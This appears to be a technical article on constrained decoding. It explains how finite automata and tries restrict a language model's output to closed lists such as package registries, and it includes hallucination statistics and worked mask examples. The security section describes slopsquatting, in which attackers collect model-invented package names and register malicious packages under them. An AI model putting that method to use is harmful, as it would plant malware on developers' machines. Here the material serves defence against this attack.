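# Constrained decoding with automata: restricting a language model's output to a fixed list of valid strings

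## Why language models produce names that do not exist

A language model writes text in small pieces, one after another, and without limits it can produce any string. Many programs need an answer from a list that someone can write out beforehand, such as the names of existing software packages or the medical codes in force. Constrained decoding methods limit the model's output during generation. A developer can compile the list into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string character by character and accepts or rejects it, and use it to give probability zero to any new piece of text that could not lead to a string on the list. The finished output is then always on the list, though it may be the wrong entry for the request.

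Constrained decoding addresses a well-documented weakness of language models, which often write plausible names that refer to nothing. Researchers have studied this most closely in package hallucination, where a model recommends installing a software package that does not exist in the relevant ecosystem, such as Python's or JavaScript's.

### How a model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are pieces of text, often several characters long. Its vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can emit. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. A common word such as "medical" can be a single token, while a rarer word takes several.

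Writing is a loop. The model takes in the context, meaning the user's request and everything written so far, and computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If ℓ(v) is the logit of token v and x is the context, then

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell(u)}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable one ("greedy" decoding) or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, and appends it to the context. Then the loop starts again, until the model emits a special end token.

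Suppose a user wants the Python library for Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging structured data, and the model has just written "pip install", the command that downloads a Python package. For simplicity, suppose only three tokens have logits high enough to matter: "google" with 3.0, "protobuf" with 2.5 and "grpc" with 1.0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 12.2 and 2.7, so softmax gives them 57%, 35% and 8%. The real package is "protobuf", but greedy decoding picks "google". A hyphen is a likely next token, and "protobuf" is likely after that because the user asked for Protocol Buffers. The command then reads "pip install google-protobuf".

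*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that masks package names, uses the same example. The paper's copy of the package list from PyPI, the public index from which pip downloads, did not contain "google-protobuf". The name still scores well because Python programs that use the library contain the import path "google.protobuf", other real packages start with "google-", and "google-protobuf" is the real name on npm, the JavaScript registry. Each token was a reasonable choice given the text the model learned from, but the generation loop never compares the growing string with PyPI's index and cannot remove a token once it is chosen. Joseph Spracklen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM for *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that a model can therefore choose tokens until no continuation leads to a valid package, and then complete a name anyway.

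The same problem occurs with packages for the Go language. Most have github.com addresses, and models imitate the form of these addresses without checking that they exist. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of Go installation commands, found that more than half of the github.com addresses the models generated did not exist.

### How often it happens

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the reference measurement of invented package names, tested 16 models on a large set of Python and JavaScript requests. Some requests were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The team collected 576,000 code samples and extracted package names in three ways: searching the answers for install commands, asking the same model which packages its code needed, and asking it which packages would help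 with the original request. They then checked every name against lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 19.7% were not in the relevant registry at that date, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The share of invented packages averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models.

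Those figures are now out of date, and newer ones depend heavily on the models tested. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five leading models of 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package mentions were invented, and between 2.15% and 3.39% of the answers contained at least one invented name. These rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, did no worse than the others. Churilov checked the names against the live registries in two rounds and compared each package's creation date with the time the model wrote the name. However, the prompts had been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data, and the models could not look anything up.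 Newer models have also appeared since.

Small models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The share of invented packages ranged from 16.1% for the best model to 47.9% for the worst, which reached 63.1% on Rust. These are older designs that people still run because they fit on modest hardware. The rates also can't be compared directly with Churilov's, because these models had to answer with a bare list of packages.

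Some published rates of invented names are probably too high because they count valid names as inventions, though not by enough to make the problem go away. Python programs import modules such as "math" that ship with the language and appear in no registry. Djire and colleagues found that treating these as inventions raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% under default settings. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted correct import names as wrong package names and relied on outdated registry lists. Fixing these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

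The rate rises steeply when the request itself contains a false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no one can satisfy. When requests asked for things that logic or mathematics rules out, models with at most 7 billion parameters wrote baseless code 84% of the time, against 32% for those with 80 billion or more. When requests asked for plausible packages and features that do not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. The largest model, DeepSeek V3.2, went along with all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Another model attributed a fictional JavaScript package for cleaning up user input to Microsoft and supplied an install command. Because the requests contained the false names, these results don't measure how often models make up names unprompted. They do suggest why making models larger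 reduces the problem only slowly, since a capable model can work out that an algorithm is impossible but cannot work out by reasoning whether someone once registered a given name.

### Why an invented name is a security risk

An invented package name becomes dangerous if an attacker registers it; otherwise, trying to install it should only produce an error message. PyPI and npm accept uploads from anyone with an email address and do not review first uploads. An attacker can ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, collect the invented names, and register malicious packages under them. When a developer later asks the model a similar question, gets the same name and runs the install command, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov estimates that collecting names this way would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

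The attack works only if the names recur, and many do. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Limiting the random draw to the more probable tokens slightly raised the rate of invented names. Many invented names are therefore outputs the model is likely to produce, rather than unlucky draws. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so registering a single name could reach the users of several companies. An attacker could not register all 104, because the registries block some names, and four of them belong to a reserved part of npm.

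Churilov followed 2,282 invented package names for about six months. People registered 25 of them, roughly 1%, and one of those packages carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have made some of the other registrations, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Measured harm so far looks small compared with the number of invented names that attackers could register. But an attacker needs only one popular name, and when an AI agent runs its own install commands, no person is there who might notice something odd.

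Outsiders can also claim names other than package names. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that coding assistants make up code repository addresses, that general-purpose AI assistants make up the names of installable add-ons, and that an attacker can register both.

### Which errors a list can prevent

Unlike most facts, a package name can be checked against a finite list of the valid names in a given registry at a given moment. Liu and colleagues argue from this that a program can prevent invalid names, since it can always decide whether a name is valid. A fixed, enumerable set of strings is called a closed list, and each string on it is an entry.

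Closed lists vary widely in size. The copy of PyPI that Liu and colleagues used had 706,618 entries. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, the 2026 release of ICD-10-CM, the catalogue of diagnosis codes that American hospitals use, has 74,719. They give sizes of 500 to more than 5,000 entries for registries of tools that an AI agent can call, and 1,500 or more for product categories. The smallest lists are intent labels, the handful of categories (such as "lost card" or "change of address") into which a customer-service program sorts incoming messages.

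Most of what people ask a model has no such list behind it. Nobody can list all the true statements about the causes of a war or the side effects of a drug, and each can be worded in countless ways, so a program that compared the model's sentence with a stored set would reject nearly every correct answer. Package names can be checked against a list because each has one exact spelling and a registry records them. The registry changes, however. Churilov put PyPI at about 857,000 names in 2026, well above the figure in Liu and colleagues' copy, so whether a name is on the list depends on the date of the copy.

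With a closed list in hand, the loop needs one more step. Before softmax, a program works out which tokens would keep the output a possible beginning of some entry. It records the result as a mask, a yes-or-no mark for every token in the vocabulary, and sets the logit of every token marked "no" to minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probabilities are

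$$p_{\text{masked}}(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u \mid x)} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Constrained decoding sets the probability of each disallowed token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens by the same factor. It allows the end token, or whatever character closes the name, only when the string so far is a complete entry in the list.

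### Valid answers and correct answers

Validity is the share of outputs that are on the closed list, and accuracy is the share that correctly answer the request. Masking guarantees 100% validity as long as the model gets to finish the name, but it does not guarantee accuracy.

After "google-", the model might give "protobuf" a probability of 70%, "cloud" 15% and "auth" 10%, with the rest on tokens that match no entry on the list. If no entry begins with "google-protobuf", the mask removes "protobuf" along with those other tokens, and the remaining 25 points scale up to 60% for "cloud" and 40% for "auth". Both lead to real packages, but neither is the Protocol Buffers library. The mask has replaced a name that pip would have rejected at once with one that installs the wrong package.

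This also happens without masks. In *Slopsquatting*, a post on a developer's blog, Schipper (2026) describes how a model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may recommend "tabula". That package is on PyPI, but it is a text-table formatter last updated in 2012; the right package is "tabula-py". In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own computer, a classifier flagged 179 package recommendations as suspect. About half of the names did not exist. The rest did, including "faiss", where the usual package is "faiss-cpu". A mask built from the full PyPI index would have blocked only the names that did not exist.

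Djire and colleagues estimated how many recommended packages were real and how many suited the task. For each task, they built a reference set from the package behind the task and up to nine others with the most similar descriptions, then counted how many recommendations were in it. Under default settings, about 70% of the recommended names were real, but only 13 to 15% were in the reference set across all the decoding methods they tried. The true share of useful recommendations is likely higher, because the set can miss suitable packages whose descriptions are worded differently, but even a generous correction would leave many valid names that are unhelpful.

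An attacker can register a malicious package under a name that a model invented. The name is then in the index, and a mask compiled from a later copy will allow it. Spracklen and colleagues raised this objection to filtering by registry in their original paper and again in *Package Hallucinations* (2025), an article for system administrators. A vetted list, such as the packages a company has approved, is a better source for the mask, but someone has to maintain it, and it excludes every good package that nobody has approved yet.

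## Turning a list of valid strings into an automaton

To build a mask, a program has to know which characters may follow the text written so far. Storing the list in a form that links each beginning to its possible continuations is easier than searching the whole list at every step. A list of four Python packages, numpy, numpydoc, scipy and h5py, is short enough to work through by hand. Numpy is also the beginning of numpydoc, and numpy, scipy and h5py all end in "py". Both features cause mistakes in practice.

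### The trie

A trie is a tree in which entries with the same beginning share a path from the root. The root stands for the empty string, and each edge carries one character. To add an entry, a program starts at the root, follows existing edges as long as they match, creates new nodes for the remaining characters, and marks the last node as the end of an entry.

Adding numpy creates five nodes below the root. Adding numpydoc reuses those five and creates three more, for d, o and c. The other two strings, scipy and h5py, share no prefix with anything else on the list, so they add five and four nodes. With the root, that makes 18 nodes for 22 characters. Strings in longer lists usually share more nodes. By Xu and Bouyarmane's count, the trie for the American diagnosis codes has about 19 nodes for every 100 characters on the list.

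A trie is a special case of a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. Daciuk, Mihov and colleagues, in *Incremental Construction of Minimal Acyclic Finite-State Automata*, define a DFA as five components, M = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is a finite set of states. In the trie, these are the 18 nodes.
- Σ is the alphabet, the set of characters the automaton can read. The four packages use 12 different characters, but software usually takes all 256 byte values, so that it can spell out any token.
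- δ is the transition function. Given a state and a character, it returns the next state, or nothing if the character cannot follow.
- q₀ is the start state, here the root.
- F is the set of accepting states, here the four marked nodes.

"Deterministic" means that a state and a character never lead to more than one next state. To read a whole string, the automaton applies δ to one character after another. If ε is the empty string, a is a character and x is the rest of the string, then

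$$\delta^*(q, \varepsilon) = q, \qquad \delta^*(q, ax) = \delta^*(\delta(q, a), x)$$

and the result is undefined if any single step is. The automaton accepts a string x if δ*(q₀, x) is an accepting state. A token of several characters simply makes several transitions in a row.

Many textbooks require every state to have a transition for every character. They send characters that can't continue a valid string to an extra "dead" state, which has no transitions to other states. The state counts given here exclude the dead state.

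### Merging shared endings

Although the trie merges shared prefixes, it stores shared endings repeatedly. For example, only "py" can follow "sci" or "h5", but the trie stores those two letters separately for each. Daciuk and colleagues define a state's right language as the set of strings that lead from it to an accepting state. Two states with the same right language are interchangeable, so one is redundant. A DFA is the smallest for its list when every state is reachable from the start and no two states have the same right language. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, this smallest DFA is unique apart from the names of its states.

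A program can find the redundant states without comparing sets of strings. Working from the ends of the entries back towards the root, it merges two states if both are accepting or both are not, and if the same characters lead from them to the same states. In the example, the last nodes of numpydoc, scipy and h5py all accept and have no outgoing edges, so they become one state. That makes "scip" and "h5p" identical, since each now has a single edge, y, to the same place. Then "sci" and "h5" merge for the same reason. The nodes before them stay apart, because "sc" needs an i and "h" needs a 5. Four nodes disappear, which leaves 14 states:

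| State | Text that leads to it | Transitions | Endings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | nothing yet | n→1, s→9, h→11 | all four entries |
| 1 | n | u→2 | umpy, umpydoc |
| 2 | nu | m→3 | mpy, mpydoc |
| 3 | num | p→4 | py, pydoc |
| 4 | nump | y→5 | y, ydoc |
| 5 (accepting) | numpy | d→6 | stop here, or doc |
| 6 | numpyd | o→7 | oc |
| 7 | numpydo | c→8 | c |
| 8 (accepting) | numpydoc, scipy, h5py | none | stop here |
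| 9 | s | c→10 | cipy |
| 10 | sc | i→12 | ipy |
| 11 | h | 5→12 | 5py |
| 12 | sci, h5 | p→13 | py |
| 13 | scip, h5p | y→8 | y |

The "py" in "numpy" does not merge with the "py" in "scipy", because "doc" can follow "numpy" but not "scipy".

For a list with hundreds of thousands of entries, the full trie can take a lot of memory before any merging starts. Daciuk and colleagues avoid this by adding the entries in alphabetical order and merging as they go. When the next entry branches off from the previous one, the states after the branching point on the previous entry's path can no longer change, so the program can merge them at once. The automaton under construction never has more states than the finished one plus the length of the longest entry.

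Merging states makes the list harder to change later. Suppose someone adds the entry h5pyd by attaching a d to state 8, where h5py ends. Because scipy and numpydoc end in the same state, the automaton would also accept "scipyd" and "numpydocd". Daciuk and colleagues solve this by copying the shared states along the new entry's path before changing them. Here the program copies states 12, 13 and 8 for h5py alone, and the automaton grows to 17 states.

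### Why the output never reaches a dead end

A completable prefix is a partial output that at least one continuation turns into an entry. "nump" is completable and "numb" is not. Call a state live if some string leads from it to an accepting state. The mask then follows from one definition. In state q, the allowed set is

$$A(q) = \{\, v : \delta^*(q, v) \text{ exists and is live} \,\}$$

where v ranges over the tokens that write at least one character, and the end token joins the set when q is an accepting state.

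If the model picks every token from the allowed set, its output is a completable prefix at every step. This follows by induction on the number of tokens written.

- At the beginning the output is empty and the automaton is in q₀. The list has at least one entry, and that entry leads from q₀ to an accepting state, so q₀ is live and the empty output is completable.
- Suppose that after t tokens the output x has led to a live state q. The next token v comes from A(q), so δ*(q, v) exists and is live. By the definition of "live", some string w leads from there to an accepting state. The automaton therefore accepts x followed by v and w, which makes that string an entry. The longer output, x followed by v, is a completable prefix, and its state is live, so the argument applies again at the next step.

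Even when a valid ending exists, the model must be able to write it with the tokens it has. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a constraint that accepts hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, combined with a vocabulary that covers only the digits. The automaton accepts "3f", but no sequence of tokens spells it. A vocabulary that includes every byte as a token prevents this, because the model can always write the missing text one byte at a time.

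The proof fails if the program checks only that a transition exists, without checking that it leads to a live state. In a textbook DFA, every character has a transition, and the impossible ones lead to the dead state. After "nump", the program would therefore accept a token such as "ert", and no continuation could then produce an entry.

Careless edits cause a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose a company withdraws its approval of numpydoc, and someone unmarks the last node of that entry in the trie but leaves the branch in place. After "numpy" the model can still generate "doc", which leads to a node where it has no outgoing edges and may not stop. The allowed set is then empty, so every logit is minus infinity and softmax divides zero by zero. The output could already no longer become a valid entry at "numpyd", because no remaining entry starts with that prefix.

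Trimming the automaton fixes this. A program starts from the accepting states, follows the transitions backwards, marks every state it reaches, and deletes the rest. In the edited trie, it deletes the three nodes for d, o and c. A trie built only by adding entries needs no trimming, because each of its nodes is on the path to some entry. Every transition in a trimmed automaton leads to a live state, so it is enough to check that the transition exists.

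### When the model may stop

Even if every token keeps the output completable, the model could still stop at an incomplete string such as "nump". The program therefore allows the end token only in accepting states, which the automaton reaches after a complete string. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that under these two rules, every output that finishes with the end token is valid. The proof is for grammars, which can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets, and a list is a simple case of a grammar.

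The rule matters most where one entry is a prefix of another. After "numpy" the automaton is in state 5, which is accepting but also has a transition on d. The allowed set contains the end token and any of "d", "do" and "doc" that are in the vocabulary. Suppose the unconstrained model gives the end token 60%, "doc" 15% and disallowed tokens the remaining 25%. After masking and renormalizing, the end token has 80% and "doc" has 20%. The mask removes continuations such as "numpy-" but doesn't change the relative probabilities of stopping at numpy and continuing to numpydoc.

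When one valid string is a prefix of another, as numpy is of numpydoc, a program that stops as soon as the output matches an entry can never produce numpydoc. A program that stops only where no further character is possible can never produce numpy, so a user who asks for numpy gets numpydoc instead. The same problem occurs in lists of tool names when a registry contains both "get" and "get_user", as Xu and Bouyarmane point out.

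When a name appears in the middle of a longer text, the character right after it marks its end instead of the end token. In the "pip install" commands that Liu and colleagues constrain, this character is a space or a line break.

### The trie is not the smallest automaton, but the output is the same

The trie for a finite list is not always the smallest DFA for it, even apart from the dead state, though Xu and Bouyarmane state that it is. The trie for the four packages has 18 nodes, while the smallest DFA has 14 states. Xu and Bouyarmane's own example, a trie for medical_billing, medical_coding and medical_records, has 29 nodes and can be reduced to 24 states. "billing" and "coding" both end in "ing", so four pairs of nodes can merge, and the last node of "records" can merge into the shared final state.

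The Myhill–Nerode theorem groups two prefixes together when exactly the same endings complete them, but Xu and Bouyarmane mistakenly give each distinct prefix its own group. Any trie with two or more leaves has nodes that can merge, since every leaf accepts and has no outgoing transitions. The trie is therefore the smallest DFA only when each entry is a prefix of the next longer one, as in a list containing only numpy and numpydoc.

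They also report a measurement that seems to support the claim. For 1,000 tool names, the automaton in XGrammar, a widely used program for constrained decoding, had 6,786 states, exactly as many as the trie of those names had nodes. The smallest DFA must have fewer states, because many of the names end on separate branches whose final states can be merged. The match suggests that XGrammar had not merged the shared endings either.

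The error does not affect the result they wanted to prove, which is that decoding with the trie gives the same output as decoding with any other correct DFA for the list. That result only requires both automata to accept the same strings. Both allow a token exactly when the output so far, followed by the token, is the start of some entry. This depends only on the list and the text, not on the shape of the automaton. Alpay and Senturk prove more generally that two grammars describing the same set of strings produce identical masks after every prefix.

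The trie and the merged automaton apply the same masks to the same logits, so greedy decoding produces the same text with either one, as does random sampling from the same seed. Xu and Bouyarmane confirmed this on 1,000 samples. The model can still distinguish "sci" from "h5" after their states are merged, because it computes its logits from the full text. The trie stores the same mask several times, which uses more memory but doesn't change the output.

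### Why an entry always comes to an end

The guarantee so far covers only outputs that finish, but with a closed list every output finishes. Every token in the allowed set writes at least one character, and no entry in the example is longer than eight characters, so after at most eight tokens the automaton is in a state that allows only the end token. For any closed list, the number of steps is at most the length of the longest entry plus one, with length measured in bytes if the alphabet is bytes. The definition of the allowed set leaves out special tokens that write no text because a model could otherwise emit them forever without changing the automaton's state.

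Daciuk and colleagues note that a trimmed DFA that accepts finitely many strings has no loops. A loop on the way to an accepting state could be repeated any number of times, so the DFA would accept infinitely many strings.

Unlike a finite list, a pattern can allow strings of unlimited length. One of Koo and colleagues' example automata accepts any unbroken run of the letter a or of the letter b. After "aaa", the model may stop or write another a, and it has the same choice after every further a. Every prefix can be completed, but the automaton never forces the model to stop. Random sampling will eventually stop if the probability of the end token stays above some fixed positive level. Greedy decoding may never stop, because another a may always score higher than the end token. A pattern that accepts any correctly formed package name, which someone might use when they have no list, has the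 same problem. It rules out illegal characters but doesn't guarantee that the package exists or that the name ends. Koo and colleagues' decoding procedure runs for a fixed number of steps, and nearly all software sets such a limit.

### When the token budget is too short

A limit on the number of tokens can break the guarantee even for a closed list. Suppose the vocabulary contains all single characters and the tokens "num", "py", "doc", "sci" and "h5". If the budget is two tokens and the model writes "num" and then "p", generation stops at "nump". Both tokens were allowed, and "nump" could still have been completed to "numpy", but it is not an entry in the list. In *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), Collura, Tit and colleagues compare 15 methods for constrained generation and find that eight, including XGrammar and the popular library Outlines, don't account for how many tokens remain. *Structural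 Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes the same failure in models that translate sentences into graphs of their meaning, where masking alone left graphs unfinished when the budget ran out.

A program can prevent this by planning ahead. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, computes for every state the smallest number of tokens that leads to an accepting state:

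$$\text{need}(q) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \in F \\ 1 + \min_{v \in A(q)} \text{need}(\delta^*(q, v)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With r tokens left, the program allows a token v only if 1 + need(δ*(q, v)) is at most r. In the example, one token is left after "num". The token "py" leads to an accepting state, so its total is 1 and the program allows it. The token "p" leads to "nump", which needs one more token, so its total is 2 and the program blocks it.

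Asadulaev proves that under this rule every output is valid whenever the budget is large enough for at least one valid output, and that no less restrictive rule guarantees this. In this example need(q₀) is 2, so no entry fits in a budget of one token, and the program can report the problem before the model writes anything. The automaton for a closed list has no loops, so computing need for every state takes only one pass backwards from the accepting states.

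Asadulaev tested the rule on JSON, a text format for structured data, using a small open model and token limits that always left room for some valid output. All 90 outputs were valid with the rule, compared with 3 of 90 without it. The low figure is due to deliberately tight limits, so it does not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. With the rule, the output stayed valid but lost information as the limit shrank. The model's description of an event lost most of its attendees, and at 32 tokens the venue and city fields were empty.

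On a closed list, the corresponding loss is a wrong entry. If the user needs "numpydoc" and the limit is two tokens, the model writes "num" and "py" and the output is "numpy", with or without the rule. Checking the output against the list afterwards won't catch the error, because "numpy" is also on the list. The only sign of the error is that generation stopped at the limit without an end token.

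The simplest protection is a token limit large enough for any entry. One token per character of the longest entry, plus one for the end token, is always enough, which makes nine for the four packages. This works when the entry is the whole answer. When a package name follows a long explanation, the explanation counts toward the same limit, and the name can still be cut off. Liu and colleagues guarantee a valid name on the condition that generation ends in an accepting state. Software that passes such names on, especially to an agent that runs the install command itself, should therefore check whether the model finished the name before running out of tokens, and discard it if not.

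## Working out which tokens each state allows

The automaton moves one character at a time, but the model writes whole tokens. If the model has written "num" and then picks the token "pydoc", the merged automaton makes five transitions, from state 3 to state 8, in one model step. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this token misalignment and identify it as the main source of complexity in software that restricts a model to a programming language's grammar. A fixed list makes the problem easier, but a program still has to find every token the automaton can read from each state.

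Those tokens, plus the end token if q is an accepting state, make up the allowed set A(q). In a trimmed automaton, a program can test a token by starting at q and following the transition for each character, rejecting the token as soon as a transition is missing.

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and ℓ the length of the longest one. Testing the whole vocabulary from one state takes at most V × ℓ transitions, which is O(V·ℓ) work. The simplest program repeats this test at every step, and nearly all of the work is wasted. For a list of 1,000 tool names and the 151,000-token vocabulary of the open model Qwen3-8B, Xu and Bouyarmane found only 72 allowed tokens at the start and an average of between 3 and 10 at each of the next five characters.

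### The masks for the four packages

Take a toy vocabulary of 19 tokens: the twelve single characters that occur in numpy, numpydoc, scipy and h5py, and the longer tokens "num", "py", "pydoc", "doc", "sci", "h5" and "python". Reading each token from each state of the merged automaton gives these masks:

| State | Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | n, s, h, num, sci, h5 |
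| 1 | n | u |
| 2 | nu | m |
| 3 | num | p, py, pydoc |
| 4 | nump | y |
| 5 | numpy | d, doc, end token |
| 6 | numpyd | o |
| 7 | numpydo | c |
| 8 | numpydoc, scipy, h5py | end token |
| 9 | s | c |
| 10 | sc | i |
| 11 | h | 5 |
| 12 | sci, h5 | p, py |
| 13 | scip, h5p | y |

The token "pydoc" is in the allowed set after "num" but not after "sci", because the list has no scipydoc. "python" is in none of the sets, although its first two letters are valid in states 3 and 12. At least five published methods produce this table, or something close to it, without testing every token in every state.

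### Tries made of tokens

A program can avoid working with characters by splitting every entry into tokens beforehand. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced GENRE, a system that finds a Wikipedia article by writing its title. De Cao and colleagues used the model's tokenizer to split each title into tokens, then stored the titles in a trie of tokens instead of characters. The allowed tokens at any point are the children of the current node, so the program never has to check the rest of the vocabulary.

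If the tokenizer splits the four packages into num + py, num + pydoc, sci + py and h5 + py, the token trie has 8 nodes, compared with 18 for the character trie. It allows "num", "sci" and "h5" at the root, "py" and "pydoc" after "num", and only "py" after "sci" or "h5".

Building the trie takes time proportional to the total number of tokens in the list's entries, and each decoding step reads only the children of one node. The method works for long lists. For example, a trie of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million titles, which average 6 tokens each, had about 6 million leaves and 17 million internal nodes and took about 600 megabytes on disk.

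A token trie merges common beginnings only where the tokenizer splits them the same way. In the toy example, "numpy" and "numpydoc" share five letters but only one token. Xu and Bouyarmane counted the nodes in tries built from made-up tool names. With 100 names, the token trie had 67% fewer nodes than the character trie (456 compared with 1,380). With 10,000 names, it had only 14% fewer (36,515 compared with 42,460). A token trie also works with only one tokenizer and accepts only one way of splitting each entry. After "num" and "py", the toy trie allows only the end token, whereas the character automaton also allows "doc".

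### An index from states to tokens

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, keep the automaton in characters and translate it into tokens once, before decoding starts. Their software library is Outlines. For each token in the vocabulary, the program does the following:

1. It finds every state that has a transition on the token's first character.
2. From each of those states, it reads the remaining characters and gives up if a transition is missing.
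3. If the automaton reads the whole token, the program adds the token to the set of the state where the walk began.

In the merged automaton, only states 3 and 12 have a transition on p, so the program walks "pydoc" from those two. The walk succeeds from state 3 but fails at the d from state 12. The toy example has 14 × 19 = 266 state-token pairs but needs only 25 walks. While the model writes, the program looks up the current state's set of allowed tokens in a hash table, which takes constant time on average. It can also store the state where each walk ended, so it doesn't have to reread the chosen token's characters.

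The published algorithm records any walk that reaches the end of the token without checking that the last state is live, so it is safe only on a trimmed automaton. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) builds the same kind of table but includes the live-state check in the definition.

With S states, the index takes up to O(S·V·ℓ) work to build. Willard and Louf treat this work as effectively irrelevant because it happens outside the decoding loop. That is reasonable for a short pattern that a program compiles once and uses many times. The trie for the American diagnosis codes, however, has 104,709 nodes, which gives 15.8 billion node-token pairs with a 151,000-token vocabulary. Skipping states that have no transition for a token's first character removes many of these pairs, but the bound still grows with the number of states times the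 vocabulary size. A list that changes with every request would need a new index each time.

### Composing the automaton with a transducer

Koo and colleagues get the same result from a standard operation on automata. They use a transducer, an automaton that writes output while it reads input. Theirs reads tokens and writes each token's characters. For every token, it has a loop that starts and ends at a root state. Each step of the loop writes one character, and only the last step reads the token. Tokens with the same beginning can share the first steps of their loops, so the transducer resembles a trie of the vocabulary.

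Composition feeds the characters that the transducer writes into the list automaton. A state of the combined machine is a pair: a state of the automaton and a position in the transducer. For the token "num", the pairs run

$$(0, \text{root}) \to (1, \text{"n"}) \to (2, \text{"nu"}) \to (3, \text{root}).$$

Only the last step reads anything, so removing the other steps leaves a single transition from state 0 to state 3 with the label "num". Doing this for every pair produces an automaton that reads tokens directly. The labels on the transitions out of a state are the tokens that state allows. Koo and colleagues prove that this automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the tokens spell a text that satisfies the original constraint.

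In the worst case, composition takes as much work as building the index, O(S·V·ℓ), since there can be that many pairs. In practice, it builds only the pairs it can reach from the start, and it rejects all tokens that share an impossible prefix at once. From state 12, for example, it follows "py" and then rejects "pydoc" and "python", because no valid string continues past scipy or h5py.

Koo and colleagues finish by determinizing the combined automaton, which can take exponential time for automata in general. Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, proved that this step is unnecessary if the character automaton is deterministic and minimal. Removing the silent steps then gives a deterministic automaton, so the whole construction takes polynomial time.

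A developer builds the vocabulary's transducer once per model and can then combine it with any list. Park and colleagues extend this approach to grammars, reusing the transducer to connect tokens to the words and symbols of a programming language. They also found that some existing grammar tools blocked valid tokens and some never finished preparing simple grammars. These errors are a reason to build on general operations that have been proven correct rather than on special-purpose code.

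### Walking the vocabulary and the automaton together

PackMonitor, the system Liu and colleagues built for package names, computes a state's mask only when the model reaches that state. It stores the vocabulary as a character trie and walks the trie and the list automaton together, following a character only if both have a transition for it. Whenever the walk reaches the end of a token, PackMonitor adds that token to the mask.

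After "sci", the automaton is in state 12, whose only transition is on p. The program follows p in the vocabulary trie and records the token "p", then follows y and records "py". The automaton is now in state 8, which has no transitions, so the walk ends. The program has visited two nodes below the root of the trie and ruled out the other 17 tokens without reading them.

A step can take O(V·ℓ) time if the automaton accepts almost anything, but on a closed list the walk usually stops after a few characters. The program stores only the automaton and one trie. This suits a list like PyPI's because a model visits only a handful of states per package name, so most masks computed in advance for the millions of other states would go unused.

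*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) uses a similar walk for database queries and describes a layout that speeds it up. The layout stores the trie in a single array, with each node next to its descendants, and records in each node the size of the branch below it. When the automaton rejects a character, the program skips the whole branch with one jump.

### Matching the whole vocabulary in one pass

Xu and Bouyarmane compute all the masks in advance, as Willard and Louf do, but walk each edge of the list's trie only once. They use the Aho–Corasick algorithm (1975), which finds every occurrence of many patterns in a text in a single pass, with the tokens as the patterns and the list as the text.

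The program first builds a matcher from the vocabulary, which is a trie of all tokens in which each node also has a failure link. The link points to the node for the longest proper suffix of the node's string that begins a token. When the next character does not fit, the matcher follows these links instead of rereading the text. For example, after "num" in "numpy", the next character is "p". No token in the toy vocabulary starts with "nump", "ump" or "mp", so the matcher falls back to "m", then to the root, and moves on to "p".

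The program then walks the character trie of the list, branch by branch, and feeds every character to the matcher. At each node, the matcher reports all tokens that end there. A token of j characters that ends at a node must have started j nodes higher up the path, so the program adds it to the allowed set of that ancestor. At the last letter of numpydoc the matcher reports three tokens:

- "pydoc" goes into the set for "num".
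- "doc" goes into the set for "numpy".
- "c" goes into the set for "numpydo".

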